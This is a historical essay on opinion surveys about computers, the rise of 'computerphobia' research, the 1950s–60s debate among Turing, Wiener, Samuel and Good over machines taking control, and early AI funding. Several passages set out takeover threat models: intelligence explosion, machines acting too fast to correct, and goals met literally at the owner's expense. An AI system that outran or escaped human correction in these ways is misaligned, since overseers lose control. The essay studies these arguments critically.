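| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62 | 29 |
| Computers threaten our personal privacy | 37 | 48 |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 36 | 50 |
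| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28 | 60 |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14 | 77 |

Fear of losing jobs to computers and the belief that computers overlook human factors were each two and a half times as common as anything resembling fear of a computer takeover. That belief is the main reason people fear delegating decisions to computers. Only 7 percent of the Canadian sample thought a computer was more intelligent than the average person. Martin claims that the ENIAC headlines of 1946 shaped opinion for decades, but even if they did, few Canadians came to believe that computers think.

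The 28 percent figure is hard to interpret because "take over our personal lives" is vague. A respondent might have imagined a machine giving orders, or just a household in which computers handled the bills, the shopping and the children's lessons. Agreement was highest among women aged 50 and over (40 percent) and lowest among women under 30 (17 percent). It was 37 percent among people with family incomes under $5,000 and 17 percent among those with $12,000 or more. The answers followed income so closely that they seem to reflect how secure people felt more than any serious thought about intelligent machines.

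The Canadian researchers' factor analysis supports this. The takeover statement belonged to their largest factor, "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", together with the statements about unemployment, family life and people becoming numbers. The statements that computers can think like humans, have almost no limits and make better decisions formed a separate factor, "Supermachine". So Canadians who expected computers to take over their lives were not especially likely to believe that computers had these abilities.

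In Canada in 1971, belief in superior machines had little to do with fear of their control. The researchers sorted respondents into four levels of fear using nine statements, none of which concerned the machine's intelligence. In the most fearful group, 15 percent believed that computers can think as humans do, compared with 10 percent in the least fearful group and 15 percent in each of the two groups in between. The most fearful people were also less likely than the least fearful to believe that computers could make some important decisions better than people (30 percent against 44). This weakens the idea that the public feared computers because it overrated them.

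In California, political scientists asked about technology more generally. La Porte and Metlay had a polling company interview a random sample of 980 adults in July 1972, and reported the results in *They Watch and Wonder* (1973). When asked what had changed most in the average citizen's life since 1945, almost half mentioned some kind of technology. La Porte and Metlay sorted the answers into 25 types, including medicine, the space programme and television but not computers. Some answers about computers may be counted under "increased industrialization and mechanization", but few people seem to have thought of computers without being prompted.

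Asked about automated factories, 64 percent of respondents said these had made life better and 19 percent said worse. But computer data banks that would give government and business administrators information about the public's "characteristics and behavior" had the least support of 12 future technologies. They averaged −0.79 on a scale from −3 to +3, slightly below genetic engineering. The description did not mention a thinking machine, and the fear it raised was that officials and companies would use computers to learn too much about people.

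### Magazine readers and students

Ahl's survey for Creative Computing ran from February to July 1975 and drew 843 responses from the United States and Germany. The magazine printed the questionnaire, which offered five answers from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". The respondents were not representative of either country, since a third had training or experience in computing and most were young. Ahl's text gives young people and students as 36 percent of the total, but the results table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, so the 36 percent must refer to the adults.

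Ahl introduced the results by asking whether people saw the computer as "Monster or savior? Slave or dictator?" None of the 17 statements in the questionnaire would have answered the second question. Those under the heading "Computer Threat to Society" concerned escaping the influence of computers, predictions that sway elections, dehumanisation and social isolation. On jobs, 63 percent of adults agreed that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated, compared with 40 percent of young people. This is compatible with the finding that 70 percent of Canadians expected computers to cause unemployment, since someone can expect computers to put typists out of work and to create an equal number of jobs for programmers.

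Perry Morrison's Australian survey, published in 1983, falls outside the period but matters because it repeated Lee's. The respondents were students at the University of New England in New South Wales. Noble and O'Connor, who later did their own study there, quote Morrison's main finding. A negative factor explained the largest share of the variation in answers, whereas in Lee's survey the "beneficial tool" factor had done so. The negative factor combined worries about lost jobs and dehumanisation with fears about the reliability of computers and their "power over the lives of individuals".

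Without the average scores from both surveys, the difference between Lee's and Morrison's results is weak evidence that fear had grown. The surveys were about 20 years apart, although Lee's publication date makes the change look quicker. The share of variation that a factor explains depends on how much people differ, not on how frightened they are on average. If all four people in the invented example raised their scores for the last two statements by a point, the correlations and the factors would stay exactly the same. Distrust was also the largest factor in Noble and O'Connor's survey, with 17.9 percent of the variation against 13.9 percent for acceptance, yet most respondents rejected several of its statements. "Computers have their own minds" had an average score of 5.7, on a scale where low scores evidently meant agreement, since the statement about the space programme scored 1.8. Among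 the same library users, 95.6 percent accepted the library's new computer catalogue.

### Whether the surveys show a rise and fall

To find a trend, researchers have to ask similar samples the same question at least twice. The surveys compare as follows.

| Survey | When | Respondents | National sample? | Question about takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 1963 | US public | Yes | Indirect: the computer as an autonomous thinking machine |
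| AFIPS–Time | 1971 | US adults | Yes | None among the questions Ahl compares |
| Social Survey Research Centre | 1971 | 1,030 Canadians | Yes | "Computers will take over our personal lives" |
| La Porte and Metlay | 1972, 1974 | Californian adults | No | None among the technologies they list |
| Ahl | 1975 | 843 people in the US and Germany | No | None |
| Morrison | Published 1983 | Australian students | No | Power over individuals, mixed with other fears |

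Only the California survey was strictly repeated with comparable samples. In the spring of 1974, La Porte and Metlay (1974, *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies*) interviewed 472 of the original respondents again, along with a new sample of 316 people. The proportion who thought automated factories had made life better was 67 percent, up from 64, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About two thirds of the people interviewed twice gave the same answer as before or one right next to it, so opinions on this subject were at least not changing from month to month with the news. The 1974 survey also asked about computers, for which there is no 1972 figure, and 73 percent said they had made life better.

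Ahl compared three results with the 1971 AFIPS–Time survey. Agreement that computers dehumanise society fell from 54 percent in 1971 to 37 percent of adults in 1975, which Creative Computing presented as a positive shift in attitude. Support for credit data banks also fell, from 75 to 64 percent, and the belief that nobody can escape computers hardly changed. Ahl described the questions as "similarly worded", so they may not have been identical. More importantly, the 1971 figures come from the general public, while the 1975 figures come from people who answered a computer magazine's questionnaire and who would probably have found computers less dehumanising than the general public did in 1971 as well.

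Later polls are no easier to compare with earlier ones. *US weighs computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in January 1980, reported a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris in which 60 percent of Americans thought that computers had improved the quality of life. That is lower than California's 73 percent in 1974, but the place and the question were different. Just over half saw computers as a threat to privacy, the subject that seems to have interested pollsters most by then.

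These surveys cannot establish a trend in fear of takeover. The one direct question was asked only once, in Canada, and the Social Survey Research Centre warned that its results were "frozen in time" and could not be used to identify trends. The Canadian results are also hard to compare with those from 1963. Several of the statements closely resemble the ones that Noble and O'Connor took from Lee and the later study, but the Canadian versions refer to "almost" no limit and "some" important decisions, and such qualifications make a statement easier to agree with. Michie's poll is no substitute because it covered computer scientists, who were hardly typical of the public.

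A usable record would have needed a national sample in the same country every few years from the late 1940s, with separate questions about whether machines would surpass people, whether they would then take control, and whether this worried the respondent. Fears about jobs and delegation would also have needed separate questions. Samples of about 1,000 people would usually have been enough to detect a change of four or five percentage points from a starting level of 28 percent. Polling organisations could easily have done this, and the most likely reason they didn't is that nobody who could pay for the surveys thought the answer mattered. IBM, the computing societies and the Canadian government wanted to know whether people would accept computers.

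### How unease became a disorder

That interest in acceptance shaped the work of psychologists, who by the 1980s were studying "computer anxiety" and "computerphobia". Sanvitale's account of how this happened begins in the 1960s, when student protesters at Berkeley used IBM punched cards as a symbol of a university that treated them as standard parts. Official reports on education then began to describe such protests as a form of fear. In 1970 a federal commission on teaching technology wrote of fears of "depersonalization, standardization, conformity". Sanvitale argues that this misread the protesters, who objected to a particular use of technology rather than to machines.

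Timothy Jay published the first scholarly definition of computerphobia in 1981, in a journal for educators. It had three parts: resistance to talking or even thinking about computers, fear or anxiety towards them, and hostile or aggressive thoughts about them. Jay's example of aggression was a slogan from the punched-card protests. Psychologists then built questionnaires in which a political opinion could count as a symptom. On one, agreeing that power would be concentrated "in the hands of the technology elite" raised a person's score for computer anxiety. From 1985 to 1988 the US Department of Education paid for a Computerphobia Reduction Program, which offered relaxation exercises and training in replacing negative thoughts. Its director admitted that students "did not flock in droves" to the offices. Many of the researchers agreed that most of the people they studied did not have an anxiety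 disorder by the standards of American psychiatry.

Sanvitale, building on work by the social psychologist Martin Bauer, calls this medicalisation, meaning that experts turned a disagreement about technology into a fault in the person who disagreed. The questionnaires are good evidence for that. It is harder to establish Sanvitale's further claim that the change grew out of a Cold War fear of falling behind. Personal computers were arriving in offices and schools in the same years, so employers and teachers had a practical reason to care about individuals who avoided them.

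The idea also appeared before 1981 and outside the United States. In 1972 the Social Survey Research Centre suggested that any programme to change how Canadians felt about computers should perhaps count as "a form of 'therapy'". Yet the volume of tables from the same project includes the remark that people "have good cause to be wary" of a computerised society. La Porte, writing about the Californian survey, rejected the charge that people uneasy about technology were irrational, because it neither explained their unease nor established whether it was justified.

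The new questionnaires made fear of a computer takeover even harder to measure. A high score for computer anxiety in 1985 could come from someone who expected machines to dominate humanity, distrusted the companies that owned them, or was afraid of breaking the keyboard and looking stupid.

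## How scientists argued about machines taking control

Pollsters hardly ever asked about machines taking control, but between 1951 and 1965 several scientists who understood computers wrote about this in some detail. Turing, one of the first, spoke in about 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. Regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

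In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He argued that they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people have destroyed their machines for fear of becoming servants to them.

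Turing's "therefore" rests only on reasons why machines would become cleverer than people. He didn't explain why clever machines would want control or how they would get it. He was also partly teasing the intellectuals in his audience, whom he expected to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. The remark shows little more than that a leading computer scientist took the possibility seriously enough to mention it on the radio.

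### Wiener's warning

Wiener made a longer case in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting entirely a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, and so they dismissed Butler.

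His first reason was that machines had begun to learn. A simple checkers machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and its opponent soon finds it rigid. A learning machine reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them. He also reported that their opponents found them original in tactics and strategy. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

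Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but the machine might work so fast that it finished before they understood it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. An off switch likewise helps only an operator who knows when to use it.

Wiener's remaining worry was that a machine might achieve the goal set for it without achieving what people actually wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener saw the same danger in nuclear war. Designers would have to train a machine on war games, because humanity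 would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it on those. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well win on points at the cost of national survival.

Hong's summary of the essay, that Butler's fictional domination by machines had become a reality, is stronger than the text. Wiener wrote that the catastrophe would come "nearer and nearer" if machines kept improving, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level "for a long time at least". He also noted that a machine can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. The factory and the war machine are therefore closer to delegation fear than to takeover fear, because in both, people hand over a decision and cannot take it back in time.

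Wiener argued more directly that machines could take control when he compared them to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought a slave could not be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. The comparison is the weakest part of the essay, because a Greek slave had his own wishes before a Roman bought him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get wishes of its own.

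### Samuel's reply and his checkers program

Samuel answered in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives a condensed version of his argument. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, everything that comes out of it was put in by someone. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

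Arthur Samuel argued that a machine's output follows entirely from its instructions and data, but his own checkers program complicated that argument when it came to beat him. He wrote the rules by which the program remembered positions and revised its way of judging them, and every move followed from those rules and from the games it had played. Yet he could not have written down the winning moves in advance, or he would presumably have used them himself. So a program's author may be unable to predict what it does, even when everything it does follows from its instructions and data.

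Samuel explained his defeats to Burck in 1964. He said the program had no information that a person could not have, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. This is a good reason to deny that the program was generally superior to Samuel. It also comes close to conceding Wiener's point about speed, because a person who needs years to check an analysis cannot correct it before the machine acts.

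The objection that a machine "only does what it is told" mostly fails to answer Wiener, whose argument did not require the machine to have a will. Samuel showed why a machine of that period would not develop one, but Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without a will, by doing exactly what the program requires. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes how this could happen. The owner intends maximum output, the program correctly derives that it should keep making bottles, and nobody has told it to check whether they are selling.

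The reply works better against the comparison with slaves, which depends on the machine having wishes of its own. The checkers program also supports less of Wiener's case than he thought, because losing a game to a machine is different from losing control of it. Samuel could stop playing whenever he liked, and the program played to win only because he had designed it to. It showed that a learning program could surprise its author, but it could never have done harm faster than anyone could react.

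Some of Samuel's colleagues would also have accepted the conclusion he presented as absurd. Newell and Simon told Burck that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, because genes program people at birth and experience does the rest. A passage reprinted in Creative Computing (1977) makes their argument in almost the same words and rejects the idea that a programmer can accurately predict what a program will do. Anyone who held this view could not be reassured by a machine's lack of free will, since people lacked it too and had often dominated one another.

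Samuel expected programs that would change their own rules, program other machines, and design and build more powerful ones. But he said people would first have to show machines how to do this, and that the still greater understanding this required would keep people in charge. His own checkers program is a problem for this argument, because he understood machine learning well enough to write it and it still played better than he did. An engineer might similarly know how to build a machine that designs computers without being able to understand its designs.

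Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He said too little was known about the brain's wiring to copy it, and guessed that the chance of success was about the same as that of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck added other people's estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection. That total is far too high, since Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion. Even 10,000 connections per cell would give only about $1 trillion. Samuel's point about the wiring did not depend on the price, but Burck's readers must have concluded that the cost alone ruled the project out.

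Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener, who died in 1964. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears "largely unjustified". He preferred a paper that he dated to 1952, in which Wiener had traced the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will. Samuel noted that Wiener had been calm then because computers were far inferior to the brain, and that microchips had since narrowed the gap, but he thought the conclusion still held. The two men may have agreed more than Samuel realised, since programming a factory to make bottles regardless of sales is a human stupidity, and in 1960 Wiener was mainly worried that machines would leave people less time to notice such mistakes.

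### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, was interested in what would happen after a machine became better than people at designing machines. His best-known statement on the subject is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). According to a note by Good, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft that April. He had written about the idea before then. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) refers readers to a remark he published in 1951 and to a 1959 research report issued by IBM, Samuel's employer. In that report, Good wrote that the result of building such a machine might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

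His argument of 1965 takes only a few sentences. With its unstated step filled in, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process accelerating.
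5. So once people have built one ultraintelligent machine, there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. Good then went straight to the explosion with the word "unquestionably", leaving out the fourth step, on which the argument mostly depends. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treated Good's passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) explains that Chalmers's version assumes a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation of machines.

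The main objection is that the gains might shrink. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes a system in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. It can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. The table compares this with a system that improves by 50 percent every time, with both starting at an arbitrary score of 100.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
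|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine is 50 percent better than the last | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 759 | 5,767 |
| Each gain is half the previous gain | 100 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 197 | 200 |

After *n* generations the first system scores 100 × 1.5ⁿ, which has no upper limit, and the second scores 100 × (2 − 0.5ⁿ), which never reaches 200. Both score 150 after one generation. So even if Good was right that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, either pattern could follow. In a middle case, each generation gains the same 50 points, and machines would eventually leave people behind, but steadily rather than in an explosion.

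Good had considered such a limit in 1962, when he wrote that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, like an overgrown business. The editor of the book added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, and Walsh makes a similar point about theoretical physics. The question is still open, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asks what a system needs for its self-improvements to compound instead of degenerating.

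Good's argument also assumes that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine. In the 1962 essay, he based this partly on evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so he thought the hard part was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. The analogy is loose, because the time evolution took to produce something is a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer.

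Even a complete intelligence explosion would only make machines superior to people. Concluding that they would take over requires a further claim about what they would do. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, like many others, ends the quotation just before this condition. The condition is uncomfortable because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had any other way to do so. Good gave no reason to think the machine would or would not be docile.

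I. J. Good was not especially frightened of machines taking control, at least in print. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In 1962 he wanted a single ultraintelligent machine under United Nations control, and suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would probably decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. Good mostly used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue for building the machine quickly, though later writers have cited it as grounds for alarm.

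### Disbelief and hostility

Two weeks after Samuel's reply, Paul Armer of the Rand Corporation issued the paper "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines". A bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2011) dates it to 30 September 1960. Armer reviewed the objections to thinking machines and worried that hostile attitudes were inhibiting research.

Many objections were about whether machines could be intelligent or have motives, not whether they were dangerous. Good recalled that when engineers were building the first flexible electronic computers, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. At meetings he often heard that a computer does only what people have programmed it to do, "except when it goes wrong". He thought this had been useful to tell beginners but was becoming less convincing now that programs played checkers and sometimes found better proofs than their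 programmers would have. Samuel still relied on the argument in 1960, including the exception for malfunctions. Another objection was that machines could not have proper motives because they felt neither pleasure nor pain. Good answered that homing missiles already behaved as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man", which answers two different complaints. Someone who thinks that intelligent machines are a myth has no reason to fear that they will take over, but might still refuse to pay for research on them. So even if Armer was right that hostility held the field back, the cause could have been disbelief as easily as fear. Armer also had an interest in the matter, because Rand employed some of the people doing the research, including Shaw. His paper is good evidence that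 someone close to the work was worried about its reputation, but showing that the hostility did any damage would take other evidence, such as rejected applications or abandoned projects.

### How the argument reached the public

In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Wiener described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the possibilities and dangers of the new machines. Time reported that he spoke of them "with mingled alarm and triumph". The press exaggerated the fear of a machine takeover and used it to sell magazines, but it did not have to invent that fear, because Wiener, a famous MIT mathematician, was publicly voicing a version of it.

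Journalists could still change the emphasis of a scientist's warning. In the interview *Machines Smarter than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He said there was definitely such a danger if people were not realistic, and that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness". A reader who saw only the headline would have expected a warning about superior machines, but Wiener's answer was about people who no longer bothered to work out what to leave to machines and what to do themselves.

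Very little of this debate concerned computers that existed. Wiener suspected that armies already used simple automatic devices in their weapons, but his bottle factory and his learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons were hypothetical. So were Good's ultraintelligent machine, Samuel's artificial brain, and the self-modifying programs that Samuel was sure people would control. The checkers program was the main evidence that both Wiener and Samuel could examine, and it showed that a program could surprise and outplay its author, as Wiener had argued.

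## How the university groups were founded, and whether fear played a part

Samuel wrote his checkers program at IBM, and in the mid-1950s companies seemed at least as likely as universities to become the main centers of AI research. Ten years later the leading groups were at MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and Edinburgh, and governments provided most of their funding. Some writers attribute part of this change to public fear, claiming that IBM gave up AI around 1960 because thinking machines frightened its customers. This is the only direct link anyone has claimed between fear of computers and where AI research took place. It could only explain events after about 1960, but two of the four groups were already at work by then.

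The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) is the fullest account of who paid for American AI. The council, which advises the US government, worked mostly from interviews, published histories and the research centres' own reports. It took little from the funders' archives apart from the Rockefeller Foundation's files. For groups those files don't cover, the council's dates and reasons need checking against the participants' recollections, which are also fallible.

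### A summer at Dartmouth

McCarthy got the idea for the Dartmouth meeting partly from a successful summer study on a defence topic at the Rand Corporation, which he had heard about. He thought that several people working full time on AI for a summer might make significant progress. He gives this account in SAILDART's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a note preserved in an archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer files. He warned that he was writing from memory and had not consulted any documents, and he thought the job needed a historian.

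The Rockefeller Foundation was a natural place to ask for money. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation had paid for a 100-ton analog computer at MIT and supported Wiener's research on feedback in the human body. Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, had written a book on information theory with Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who signed the Dartmouth proposal. Weaver and his colleague Robert Morison were still sceptical, and Morison pressed McCarthy and Shannon to invite a wider range of people. They took much of his advice and brought in Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, chief designer of IBM's 701 computer, as fellow organisers. The National Research Council believes McCarthy would not have got the foundation's attention without Shannon.

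McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months, and Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000, but the foundation's archive is the better source. In a letter of 30 November 1955, Morison called the grant "a modest gamble" and said the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly". He worried about spending much money on something so obscure, but gave no sign of fearing what intelligent machines might do. The grant mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own researchers.

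In return, McCarthy and colleagues offered the prospect of "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems. McCarthy did not think they had made one. Some of the people he invited never came, and most of the others stayed briefly and at different times. They did no real joint work and produced no final report. He doubted that they had spent all the money. But the meeting had given the subject a name, and he believed this was why MIT took him and Minsky seriously two years later.

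### A business school and a verbal agreement

Newell and Simon already had money and a computer. Simon had become a consultant to Rand in 1951 and met Newell there. The Air Force, which had set up Rand after the war, paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist and for the Johnniac, the computer that ran it. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, Shaw squeezed the program into the machine's tiny memory.

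At Carnegie, Newell and Simon worked in the Graduate School of Industrial Administration, which Simon had helped to found. The school pioneered the teaching of quantitative social science to managers, and the Ford Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force funded it heavily. Newell followed Simon there and in 1957 finished Carnegie's first doctoral dissertation in AI, "Information Processing: A New Technique for the Behavioral Sciences". The sponsors were paying for a better understanding of how people solve problems and make decisions, which Newell and Simon pursued by writing programs that imitated human reasoning. Newell later stressed that this work belonged to the school's larger agenda. Carnegie's group therefore has no founding proposal. It grew inside a business school on mostly military money and stayed small until 1962.

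MIT's project had an even more casual start, in 1958. McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky approached Jerome Wiesner, the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, that spring, and the project's first memo is dated September 1958. The National Research Council dates the project to September 1957, but elsewhere in the same chapter it describes Rochester as apparently supporting the project's creation in 1958.

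The military funded Wiesner's laboratory, and he agreed orally to give McCarthy and Minsky, both assistant professors of mathematics, "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". The laboratory had also agreed to support six graduate students in mathematics, and the two men promised only to supervise some of them. Nobody seems to have written a proposal or specified what the project would produce. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research also supported Minsky's early work.

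IBM was still helping at this stage. Rochester spent 1958–59 at MIT as a visiting professor and worked with McCarthy on Lisp. McCarthy's first memo on the language, from September 1958, survives only because Rochester kept a copy, which he annotated.

### ARPA's trusted groups

The scale changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up an office for computing research, the Information Processing Techniques Office. Its first director was J. C. R. Licklider, who had taught at MIT and then worked for BBN, a nearby military contractor.

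Licklider and his successors at ARPA, Ivan Sutherland and Robert Taylor, chose people they trusted and agreed on broad aims, and the researchers then decided what to work on. According to Communications of the ACM, ARPA supported well-connected groups without competitive review and without asking them to commit to particular results. Public research agencies usually invite applications, ask outside experts to compare them, and pay for a specified piece of work, but Licklider's office did none of this formally.

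Project MAC at MIT was a large ARPA project on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and it absorbed Minsky's AI group. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives. That was about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant, but it was also about what IBM charged to rent a single 7090 computer for a year, so the sum was less extravagant than the comparison with Dartmouth suggests.

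Licklider later went back to MIT to run Project MAC, then returned to ARPA for a second term as director. Communications of the ACM calls such arrangements "a little too cozy by modern standards", but credits ARPA with spectacular successes in time-sharing, computer graphics and the network that became the Internet. The method suited a new subject in which most of the qualified reviewers would have been applicants themselves, but it was less fair to researchers outside the favored groups. The National Research Council lists nine universities, including Maryland, Texas and Pennsylvania, in a second tier below MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute. Researchers whom ARPA passed over had few other sources of funding, because the civilian National Science Foundation made few grants for computing research in those years.

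ARPA had a military reason for funding AI research. Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. He made this case on the agency's behalf, and McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat their research as essentially free of immediate applications for the next 10 to 15 years, until Congress and the agency began to demand clearer military benefits. The use Licklider proposed was also uncomfortably close to what Wiener had warned about in 1960, although a system that informs a commander is very different from one that decides to start a war.

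Newell's group at Carnegie also gained much more from ARPA than it had received before. Newell wrote in 1984 that ARPA's effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings". Communications of the ACM notes, however, that Carnegie was not at first in the same league as MIT and Stanford.

Stanford's group formed after McCarthy moved there. *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989) dates the move to 1962, while the National Research Council dates both the move and the creation of the laboratory to 1963. Most likely, he arrived in 1962 and had an ARPA-funded project running in 1963. ARPA increased Stanford's allocation in 1965, which paid for better computers and five large team projects.

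Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, arrived the same year. *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989) describes how ARPA had recruited him in 1964 for a time-sharing project at Berkeley, and how he then continued ARPA-sponsored AI work at Stanford. The agency seems to have cared more about which researchers it funded than about which university employed them.

The group with the most openly military aim was outside the universities. Charles Rosen's centre, founded in 1966 at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment". This work produced Shakey, the robot that Life magazine called an "electronic person" in 1970.

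### Edinburgh without ARPA

According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Michie's wartime codebreaking introduced him to computing and convinced him that people could build machines that think and learn. By the early 1960s he thought the time was right to try, and the small group he started in 1963 had grown into a full department by October 1966.

The department was as large as it was because Michie persuaded two men from Cambridge to join him, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had been planning a brain research institute. All three wanted to use computers to study intelligence, but Michie was looking for principles for designing intelligent robots, while the other two hoped computer models would explain how human minds work. Each kept his own section, and Howe reports that they disagreed from the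 start.

Edinburgh's own accounts differ on who paid for the department. One credits the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity. Williams credits a large grant from the Science Research Council, the government's main funder of university science, held jointly by Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory. The evidence for the council is stronger. Howe also names it as the main sponsor of Edinburgh's AI research, and it later asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field, which makes most sense if its own money was at stake. Nuffield may well have given a smaller grant, perhaps towards the plan for a brain institute. The award letters would show how much each paid. The council was founded only in 1965, so someone else must have funded the group's first two years.

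### IBM and the "quick moron"

In 1956 IBM looked like a strong rival to these groups. It welcomed McCarthy to its research laboratories after the Dartmouth meeting, and he thought it "looked like a good bet to pursue artificial intelligence research vigorously". Besides Samuel's checkers program, Rochester's department had a chess program by Alex Bernstein and a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter. Gelernter's program could prove theorems by 1959, and McCarthy considered it IBM's best AI work up to then.

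McCarthy wrote in the SAILDART note that IBM had never been interested in AI but had tolerated it until the company "became intolerant of AI in 1959", and that it stayed so until about 1983. He thought Rochester's career at IBM had probably suffered because of his enthusiasm for AI. The National Research Council reports that an internal IBM document of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI". The two accounts give similar dates, but neither explains why IBM turned against AI. The council cites no source for the document, so readers cannot tell from its account who wrote it or what they objected to.

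Pamela McCorduck gives the reason in her history *Machines Who Think*, in a passage that *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes. She writes that IBM had let Bernstein use its first 704 computer, hoping to show businesspeople that a machine that could play chess could also solve difficult business problems. But stockholders challenged IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Jr., to explain why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives also began to worry that the machines would prove "so psychologically threatening that customers would refuse to buy them", so they started a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron", able to do only what people told it to do.

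In McCorduck's passage, the stockholders thought the game programs were trivial, and the sales executives thought they were alarming. Only the second complaint involves fear. The passage also describes a decision about selling computers, but it does not say that fear ended the research. NCCU makes that connection, writing that Watson had had enough and that IBM suspended its AI projects as a result. It cites Crevier's history of AI for Watson's reaction.

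According to the National Research Council, IBM continued to work on checkers and chess, which fits poorly with both explanations. Stockholders had supposedly complained about those programs, and newspapers had made them famous. A company that wanted to calm either group would presumably have stopped the checkers and chess programs first. Samuel was still explaining his checkers program to Fortune in 1964.

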